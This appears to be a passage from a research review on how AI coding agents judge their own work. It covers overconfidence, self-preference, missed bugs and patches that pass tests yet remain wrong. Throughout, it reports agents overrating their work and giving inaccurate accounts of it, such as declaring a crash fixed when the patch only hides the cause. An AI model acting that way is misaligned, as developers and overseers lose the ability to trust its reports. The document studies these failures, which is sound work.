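Suvarna and colleagues also ran a test in which a higher success rate could not help. They took Qwen's 32 attempts at each task, showed each model the commands and outputs, had it score every attempt, and counted the highest-scoring one as its choice. On TBLite, choosing at random would yield a working solution 42% of the time, and choosing perfectly would yield one 85% of the time, because some tasks had no successful attempt. Qwen's choices worked 54% of the time, Tmax's 55% and GLM's 65%.

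GLM's advantage can't come from knowing which tasks are hard, because it was choosing between attempts at the same task. GLM also did better when it and Qwen each judged their own attempts. On TBLite, GLM closed 74% of the gap between random and perfect choice, compared with 28% for Qwen. On the harder benchmark, the figures were closer, at 52% and 41%. This is fairly good evidence that judgement improves with capability, although it comes from three models, two of them small.

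Results across model families are less consistent. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, which involve writing short Python functions that use software libraries. They warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, then asked for the solution in a separate prompt.

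The researchers ordered each family by a general capability score, which mostly but not always follows release date. Every model was overconfident. Overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose in the Claude family, but followed no trend among the Llama or GPT models. Most models sorted tasks better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5). Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of their competitors, but only the Claude family seemed to improve with capability. The AUROC trend is better evidence of improving judgement, since overconfidence would have fallen anyway as the models solved more tasks.

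Newer models may assess themselves better than these results suggest. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could use it to solve a short task before giving its "advance" estimate. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also several releases behind the current ones.

### How recent agents grade themselves

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studies whether agents can control how long they work, but an appendix covers how they grade their own results. The tasks come from ProgramBench, where an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to recreate the program from scratch without internet access. Hidden tests score the result out of 100, and the agent estimates that score without seeing the tests. The estimate is therefore a predicted score, not a probability that a patch is correct.

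Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 printed their self-scores at the end of the run. Their real scores averaged 65.1% and 60.5%, and both overrated themselves by 20 points on average. The self-scores had little correlation with the results and stayed high even when the programs failed.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, graded themselves in a follow-up message after finishing. Sol averaged 82.0% accuracy and still overrated itself. It rated several programs in the mid-90s that scored below 50%. Opus 5 averaged 96.8% and usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it rated two programs at 86% that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

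The arithmetic suggests that Opus 5 overrated its work less than Opus 4.8 because the work improved, not because it became better at judging it. Opus 4.8 must have given itself about 85% on average, and Opus 5 apparently gave itself much the same, while the real score rose by 32 points. When Opus 5 did badly, its self-score was again far too high. Asked to rebuild the PHP programming language, both Opus 5 and Sol recognized that the work had gone poorly but still guessed around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

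Agents' forecasts of their own running time can also look calibrated by accident. Opus 4.8 predicted an average of 99 minutes and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5. Both models' forecasts barely varied with the real length of the task, but Opus's average running time happened to be close to its usual forecast.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call all of these findings preliminary and report them separately from their main results. The older and newer pairs also answered different prompts, so the comparison between generations is only suggestive. The self-score experiments did not include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which appear elsewhere in the paper.

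According to Hill's *Claude Opus 4.8 catches four times more of its own coding mistakes*, Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. This more favourable claim comes from the model's developer, and the source here is a news article. It could be true alongside the 20-point gap, since a model can mention more flaws and still give the whole program too high a score.

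*NIBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on scientific claims from brain imaging research. The models decided whether the data supported each claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. With access to the data, both were right 73.1% of the time, but Opus 5.5 was more often too certain (18 times, versus 11 too cautious), while Astra was more often too cautious (22 times, versus 7 too certain). Researchers supplied the claims, so these results are limited evidence of how either model rates its own patches. They do show that two current models can be equally accurate and need opposite corrections.

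### Confidence in rare programming languages

The same arithmetic applies to a single model that is good at some kinds of work and poor at others. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, for the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. They were most overconfident in languages they handled badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and less overconfident or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. The weakest models also overrated themselves more than GPT-4o did.

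A model could show this pattern just by being equally confident in every language, without being especially blind to its mistakes in rare ones. For example, a model that is 80% confident everywhere, but gets 90% right in Python and 50% in COBOL, is 10 points underconfident in Python and 30 points overconfident in COBOL. The paper leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical, which has also long been disputed for the human version.

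The paper's most prominent correlation is a positive one (0.775) between accuracy and the difference between two kinds of stated confidence, so it doesn't show that overconfidence is greater where accuracy is low. The evidence for that claim is the paper's charts and its correlations with the rarity of the language. The paper also reports the same correlation and the same tiny p-value for the 37 languages and for the six models. At least one of those entries is an error, because even a perfect rank correlation across six models would have a p-value of about 0.003.

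Even if the cause is statistical, a model's stated 80% confidence deserves less trust when it is working in COBOL than when it is working in Python, and a calibration fitted on Python tasks will not correct for this. It is uncertain how far this applies to agents, because the paper reports a weaker effect when models write code and tested code writing in only eight languages.

### Does the estimate improve as the work goes on?

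Barkan and colleagues expected models to predict their success better as they became familiar with a task. The researchers collected estimates from ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified. The prompt told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

The models' self-assessment mostly did not improve as expected. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, the final estimate distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first tool call. The two reasoning models from each company did no better than the others.

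The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence initially rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. It then rose slowly on the failing tasks too, and the separation shrank. Every run adds edits and passing checks, and these seem to have raised the models' estimates whether or not the fix was right. Several Sonnet models regained much of the lost AUROC when the researchers asked them, after submission, to reflect on the result.

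In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, confidence fell in the middle of the run. Fresh copies of the model assessed unfinished work they had not done themselves in those experiments, whereas here the model doing the work estimated its own chances. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

Progress helps much more in web research. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models hard questions, most of which required long searches, and had them state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, this confidence had an AUROC of about 0.60. It was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, then jumped to 0.85 at the final step.

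The way these agents search may explain the jump. For one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for laureates' headmasters, then for both together, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. Then it opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 85% and finally 95%. The early figures applied to search directions that the agent later abandoned. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome before the last change, but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

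The final step may be so informative because the agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question, such as whether Bartels was an ambassador in the 1970s. A coding agent has no equally complete list of what a hidden test will check. Li and colleagues found that restarting a run when its final confidence was low worked better than intervening partway through. This approach is sensible for research questions, but there is less evidence to support it for patches.

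Size did not help with sorting in this experiment. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-27B, had a final AUROC of 0.92 on BrowseComp, and the largest, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, had 0.79.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. All three produced scores that were useful for ranking but consistently higher than the actual success rate.

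### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models become more careful after a few expensive mistakes, as people often do, by offering them nine programming contracts in a row. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in the conversation.

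The researchers chose tasks that either every model or no model had solved, and arranged them in all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that chose perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers adjusted the set of tasks slightly for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.

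GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The lesson was hard to miss because the instructions described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence.

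What the successful models learned was mostly to accept less. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve at all. An invented example shows how a model can still profit without sorting any better. Suppose it states only two probabilities over 100 contracts:

| Stated chance | Solvable | Unsolvable | Actual success | Profit if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 20 | 67% | $20 |
| 70% | 10 | 30 | 25% | −$20 |

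Accepting all 100 contracts earns nothing. Declining those rated at 70% earns $20, even though the estimates and the AUROC (0.70) are unchanged.

Accepting the 70% contracts is a mistake only because the 70% estimate is wrong. Each contract gains or loses a dollar, so any contract with a true chance of success above 50% makes money on average. Barkan and colleagues therefore tested whether the models' decisions would make sense if their stated probabilities were correct. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a probability cutoff that separated the accepted contracts from the declined ones. For every model, nearly all the decisions fitted such a cutoff.

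The cutoff also reveals how the model weighs losses against gains. At the cutoff probability p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the profit so far and u(w) is the value the model's choices imply for it. Set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. A cutoff of 70% at w = 0 then gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense. That explains how a modest drop in stated confidence could produce a large drop in acceptance. If the cutoff is 80%, an estimate that falls from 85% to 75% turns a yes into a no, even though both numbers are far above the true rate of 50%.

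So the main fault lay in the models' probability estimates, which they acted on consistently. The test is fairly lenient, though. The models gave the estimate and the decision in the same short reply, which encourages the two to match. Also, if a model accepts 95% of contracts, some cutoff will match at least 95% of its decisions, even if those decisions don't depend on its estimates.

Correcting only the probabilities could also backfire, because a model's caution can make up for its overconfidence. Accurate estimates for the two groups in the example would be 67% and 25%. A model that still required 80% would decline all 100 contracts and earn nothing.

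## Why does a wrong proposal look right to the model that made it?

In the contract experiment, the models acted sensibly on probabilities that were wrong. Those probabilities are too high on average, and they barely distinguish good work from bad. The two faults may have different causes. Something that raises every probability equally can explain only the first, so the second needs a cause that mainly affects wrong proposals.

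### Missing knowledge

The simplest explanation is that the model makes a mistake because it doesn't know something, and it still doesn't know it when it reviews the result. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a likely example. Claude reported a crash in a recursive function (one that calls itself) and submitted a fix. The fix stopped the crash, and the engineer who had written the function found Claude's explanation plausible. But the program's output was now empty, and its unit tests failed as soon as they were run. The engineer knew that the function's real inputs would never make it call itself more than a few times. Claude had not taken this limit into account, and rereading the patch was unlikely to reveal it.

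If a model has stable blind spots, it should repeat its mistakes when it starts over. *SPLASH* (2026) found this pattern in security flaws. For 86% of the programs that worked but were insecure, every other program sampled for the same task was insecure too. The model's uncertainty while writing was a weak warning sign, with an AUROC of 0.61. Most of the flaws were missing security checks, so a reviewer had to notice something that wasn't in the code. The problem was worst when the security tests enforced requirements that weren't in the prompt, so the tasks were partly to blame.

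Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, which suggests that a model is especially likely to miss mistakes when it reviews its own work. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies.

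Studies in other fields also found that different models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors.

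These figures probably overstate how much the models' gaps in knowledge overlap. The 33% baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, but question writers often include one that would mislead almost anyone. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. As a model improves, such cases make up more of its apparent errors, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. People who work separately also make the same mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed versions of a program often failed on the same inputs, partly because of ambiguous specifications and common design habits.

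### Knowledge that the review doesn't use

Models can often explain an error once someone points them towards it, so missing knowledge can't be the whole reason they overlook it. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a blog post from March 2026, reports a test by an engineer who posts as KatanaLarp. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote code for ten common situations and then reviewed it in the same conversation. Over more than 3,700 trials, open-ended reviews caught critical production failures only 13% of the time. When the engineer asked a pointed question about the failure, the models explained it every time.

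One task was a function that retries failed requests after one second, then two, then four. The models reviewed it and called the logic sound. But when a service goes down, every client waits for the same intervals, so they all retry at the same times, which can keep the service from recovering. When the engineer asked what would happen with 1,000 clients, the models described this failure and recommended adding randomness to the waits.

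In another task, the code loaded an entire database table into memory before writing it to a file. A review wrongly praised the code for handling the rows one at a time, even though the code was in the conversation. When asked about a table with 500 million rows, the model calculated that the data would take up about 500 GB and the process would crash.

The models found ordinary faults, such as wrong logic or missing error handling, much more reliably than problems outside the code, where they did worst. For example, one task was a scheduler that would run every job twice if two copies of the service were running. In an open review, four of the five models never mentioned this, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time.

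The 100% figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. A question about 1,000 clients already contains the condition that triggers the failure, so the model only has to work out the consequences, which is easier than thinking of the condition in the first place. The engineer chose the scenarios because they contained failures, so the test doesn't show how often pointed questions would raise false alarms about sound code. A user who asks for a simple retry function may also not need one that copes with 1,000 clients.

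The closest published study, *Broken by Default* (2026), had five somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, review 89 vulnerable programs they had written themselves. They flagged 70 of them (79%). GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own. Yet explicitly telling models to write secure code improved the results by only four percentage points on average. The models could recognize most of the flaws, but that ability had little effect on the code they wrote.

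Other results on security prompts are more encouraging. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites earlier work in which a short security instruction reduced vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56%, and models asked to repair their own vulnerable code succeeded about half the time. However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate review prompts can make a model more likely to reject correct code.

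Finished code can also mislead the model that reviews it. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied models that write code and then write tests for it. When the code was faulty, the tests often repeated the fault. They detected 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently of the code. This suggests that the models had knowledge that the faulty code kept them from using.

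*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found a similar effect when it gave models faulty code and asked for unit tests. Only 2.98% of the tests were effective, meaning they failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. The models also wrote many more tests that confirmed the wrong behaviour than when given the corrected code.

This could make an agent bad at telling its correct proposals from its wrong ones, as well as overconfident. An agent that writes its tests around a faulty patch will see them pass, and so have more evidence that the patch works. A correct patch passes its tests too, so the two look alike in the agent's record.

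### A preference for its own work

A model might also overrate a proposal because the proposal is its own. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found that GPT-4 could recognize its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text. But a model that rates its own answers above other models' answers may simply have written better ones.

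Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this problem by comparing the models' ratings with human ones. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = α + β × human score + γ × own

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The term β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones, and γ is the self-preference. Suppose α is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, and people rate two answers at 0.5. The judge then gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own. The full version also allows for differences in leniency between judges and for favouritism towards models from the same family.

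Nine models each answered 596 summarization and question-answering prompts, and three people rated every answer. Self-preference was far smaller than in the example, at around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.9 and 1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. A bias this small can change the ranking of closely matched models, but it can't explain a gap of 30 to 50 percentage points between confidence and success.

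The prompts in that experiment weren't coding tasks, and self-preference may be stronger elsewhere. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, including short programs, and its results varied widely between judges. According to Khullar and colleagues, it showed that self-preference was disproportionately harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong.

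Khullar's own experiment showed the same asymmetry. Correct and wrong patches were harder to tell apart in the original conversation, mainly because scores rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones.

The bias appeared mainly when the model had actually written the patch and was continuing from it. Telling a model in a new conversation that an insecure patch was its own typically changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4 also still sorted GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when they were presented as its own work from earlier in the conversation. Pride of authorship therefore does not seem to be the cause.

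A fresh conversation removes most of this effect. The reviewers in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues worked in fresh conversations and were still badly overconfident, so self-preference explains at most a small part of their overconfidence.

### Rewards for a confident guess

Training may also teach models to sound certain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing, and that developers encourage guessing when they optimize models for these benchmarks. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

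For example, suppose two models face 100 tasks. Both are certain to solve 60 of them and have a 25% chance of solving each of the other 40.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score with a 3-point penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that always answers ranks higher, although 30 of its answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score of an answer is then

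p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

SWE-bench scores each attempt as either right or wrong, so an agent that admits it can't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch.

The argument explains why a model would submit a doubtful patch, but not why it would claim to be 90% sure that the patch works. The hidden tests score only the code, so an agent could submit its best attempt, state a 30% chance of success and lose nothing. This kind of scoring gives the agent no reason to either admit its doubts or exaggerate its confidence.

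An incentive to exaggerate could come from preference training, in which people or other models compare responses and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that this training rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, but does not measure this.

There is some direct evidence that later training damages calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning. They explain that initial training favours calibration because it penalizes the model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If the model's probabilities were consistently too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the penalty, so training tends to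 remove such errors. Reinforcement learning optimizes for a different goal and doesn't provide this correction.

These charts cover the probabilities that models assign to options A to D, not an agent's verdict on a patch. Kadavath and colleagues could correct much of the miscalibration in their models with a single adjustment, which suggests that preference training had mostly changed the level of the probabilities. Incentives are therefore a plausible cause of overconfidence, but they don't readily explain why agents give good and bad patches such similar scores.

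### Small errors over many steps

Overestimating the success rate of each step by one percentage point can make the estimate for a long run far too high. If an agent succeeds at 98% of its steps but believes the figure is 99%, it expects to complete 82% of its 20-step runs and actually completes 67%. The gap grows to about 25 percentage points at around 70 steps, then shrinks as both the expected and actual completion rates approach zero.

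This calculation assumes that steps are independent, that the agent can't recover from mistakes, and that it multiplies its confidence in each step to get an overall estimate. Real agents don't appear to multiply this way. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99% before it started. A 20-step run without recovery would need a 99.95% success rate at each step to justify that figure. Agents seem to judge the task as a whole, so the calculation shows how little room for error a long run allows but doesn't explain how agents arrive at their estimates.

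Recovery changes the result considerably. Suppose the agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and notices and repairs a share r of its errors. The run then succeeds with probability

R = (1 − e(1 − r))ᵀ

where T is the number of steps. If e is 2% and the agent repairs half of its errors, a 20-step run succeeds 82% of the time, so the seemingly overconfident agent was right. But if that agent believes it repairs 90% of its errors, it expects to succeed 96% of the time. It is now overconfident because it overrates its ability to notice mistakes.

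Repair also tends to leave behind the errors that the agent didn't notice. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 60 of 100 runs, and notices and repairs half of them. It submits 30 wrong patches, all of which seem fine to it. If it gives the same score to every patch that seems fine, its AUROC is 0.5. An agent can therefore be good at finding its mistakes while it works and still be unable to tell which of its finished patches are wrong.

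No experiment here measures the size of this selection effect. Real agents sometimes notice a problem and fail to repair it, which may give them reason to score that patch low. A new prompt can also direct a reviewer to something the agent never examined, as the bug-hunting prompt did in the OpenLibrary task. But selection would explain why agents are highly confident in their patches yet poor at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

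### Is checking easier than producing?

A common reply is that models should make good reviewers because it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for language models after their initial training. Leaving out some correction terms, it is

rate of wrong answers ≥ 2 × rate of wrong judgements about validity

A model that often misjudges whether an answer is valid must therefore produce wrong answers even more often. But in this theorem, the model judges a mixture of answers, half correct and half errors drawn at random. When a model reviews its own work, the errors are the ones it was inclined to make.

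For example, a model asked for someone's birthday might give the correct date half the time and one particular wrong date the other half. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and the theorem treats the model as accepting any date to which it gives a probability above 1 in 364. The model therefore accepts the correct date and rejects every wrong date except the one it gives, so it judges 99.86% of the mixture correctly. But it also accepts all of its own answers, half of which are wrong.

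The theorem's checker uses only the probabilities that produced the answer. A model could do better by checking differently, such as by working through the problem again or running a test. Researchers disagreed early on about how much a model could improve its answers without outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 and found that they failed to improve their answers without outside feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly et al., 2024) reported similar limits on reasoning and planning tasks, but *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that models can correct themselves without outside help.

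*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) helps explain the disagreement. It compared how models responded to the same error in their own output and in text from elsewhere. The "blind spot" rate measures how often a model fails to correct errors in its own output that it can correct when they come from elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 41.4%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average by 89.3%, to about 7%.

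The models could evidently correct these errors but rarely began to do so unprompted. But the word "Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong, and these figures don't show how often it would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often start such corrections themselves, and this clearly helps while they are producing an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

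There is less evidence that reasoning improves a model's review of its finished work. All five models in KatanaLarp's test used extended reasoning, and their open reviews still missed most of the production failures. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its own code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce its bias. Compared with other models in the unit-test experiment, reasoning models tended to write more effective tests when shown correct code, but also more tests that confirmed the bug when shown faulty code. If a model starts from faulty code, more reasoning can help it produce a better defence of the mistake.

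## What do confident errors look like in real debugging and engineering work?

A wrong patch usually reaches the developer with passing tests and a clear explanation, just as a right one does. Counting the right and wrong patches requires people who know the software well. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published such a count in March 2026.

### Patches that maintainers would send back

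METR recruited four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 patches that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, as they would with any contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

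On average, the models' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test score. Some of that gap reflects how strict the maintainers were. When METR showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points.

Together, the two gaps show what happens to an average batch. If s is the percentage of tasks with a patch that passes the tests, and m is the percentage with a patch that the maintainers would merge, then

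s − m = 34.9

s − m/0.68 = 24.2

Out of 100 attempts, about 58 pass the tests. Maintainers accept about 23 of those as written and request changes to the other 35. Adjusting for the maintainers' strictness raises the 23 to about 33, so a little over 40% of the patches that pass are still not good enough. METR summarizes this share as "roughly half".

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches from models as often as good patches from people, and that they never accept a bad one. Pickiness about final details probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. METR also counted every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. By that measure, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

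The maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke other parts of the code. Other patches didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. These failures are the most serious, because a developer who trusts the tests will close the issue with a bug still in the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the change was mostly that patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality.

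The audits of SWE-bench Verified described earlier found that some of its tests also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting good patches. METR's maintainers checked 27 tasks for this fault and found it in only one, but OpenAI had selected the tasks its model failed most often.

The newest model in METR's study is about a year old, and the models had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

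### Security fixes that passed every check

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers newer models and stricter automated checks. The team, based at Georgia Tech, tested ten combinations of agent and model, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on 63 crashes from the final of a US government contest in finding and fixing software flaws. Each agent received the code, an input that crashed the program and the crash log. After every attempt, a script compiled the patched program, ran the project's tests and replayed the crashing input. If any step failed, the agent saw the error and could try again, up to a total of three attempts.

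The researchers then read all 630 resulting patches and found 145 that had passed every check but were still wrong. Depending on the combination, between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed were wrong.

The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes. The weakest correctly fixed about 36, and about 60% of its passing patches were correct. An earlier agent from 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly fixed 33 of the same crashes, but a slightly higher share of its passing patches, about 62%, was correct. Each combination ran only once, so small differences mean little.

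The table shows what was wrong with the 145 patches. Some patches count in more than one row.

| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the program's normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check for a missing value, followed by an early exit that skipped later processing |
| Treated the symptom instead of the cause | 38 | A larger buffer in place of a corrected size calculation |
| Added a check that was too weak | 28 | A size limit that still allowed huge allocations |
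| Used the wrong function or type | 15 | A buffer size based on a length that the attacker controls |
| Chose the wrong kind of defence | 15 | Restricting a dangerous lookup to certain protocols instead of disabling it |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect patch |

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a much lower success rate. 1Password sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has published the patches and its tools for others to check.

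The company asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, in software including Linux, Chrome and Google's Gemini CLI. It chose flaws whose complete fix required changes in several places, and made 540 attempts per model and flaw with different prompts and settings. It then excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the published fix. Of the remaining 6,080 patches:

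- 26.0% fixed the flaw without changing the program's behaviour in any way that mattered.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

1Password had expected a success rate above 67%. The 26% includes prompts that deliberately gave the models wrong information. With only correct information about the flaw and its fix in the prompt, the rate was 31%, which is the fairer figure for a well-informed user. Results also varied widely among the six flaws, and after publication 1Password received feedback that its constraints may have held the agents back. Team Atlanta's agents did better partly because they had a crashing input to test against and could retry after a failed check. The crashes they worked on also covered a broad range of projects rather than a selection of difficult repairs.

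When the prompt gave a wrong cause or suggested the wrong fix, the clean-fix rate fell to 15%. A model that starts from a wrong diagnosis can still write a patch based on it.

### From a crash to a patch that hides it

A simplified example shows how an agent can stop a crash without fixing its cause. A program reads eight records from a file into a buffer, an area of memory with room for exactly eight. A loop then processes the records, but a counting mistake makes it run nine times. On the ninth pass, it reads past the end of the buffer, and the program crashes.

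The crash log shows a read past the end of the buffer at the line inside the loop. The agent finds where the program creates the buffer and concludes that it is too small, which is a plausible reading of the log. It doubles the buffer to 16 places, so the ninth read now falls inside it. The agent replays the crashing input, and the program doesn't crash. The project's tests also pass, because none of them counts the records. The agent reports that an undersized buffer caused an out-of-bounds read and that the problem is fixed.

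Most of that report is true. The program did read past the end of the buffer, and the larger buffer does prevent it. But the program now processes a ninth record made of whatever was in memory, and it no longer crashes, so nobody is alerted. The agent's only mistake was the diagnosis, and its checks couldn't expose that because the larger buffer would have stopped the crash whether or not the diagnosis was right. To test the diagnosis, the agent needed to ask why a file with eight records led to a ninth read.

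Team Atlanta found real patches of this kind. In one, an agent doubled the size of a buffer, and the program then silently read garbage. In another, a program crashed because it used a dangling pointer, a reference to memory that is no longer valid. Several agents reset the pointer where the program crashed, but the correct fix was in a shared function that should have set the pointer to null. The replayed input took the one route that the agents had repaired, and any other route to the same pointer remained dangerous.

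1Password found that even among the patches that did remove the flaw, more than a third were fragile because they blocked the way to a dangerous operation instead of removing the operation. In one case, Spring AI, a software framework, passed users' input to a component that could run commands. Both models often made certain characters in the input harmless, which stops the known attack. The sound fix is to replace the component with a restricted one, so that no input can do harm.

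### Wrong diagnoses in cloud systems

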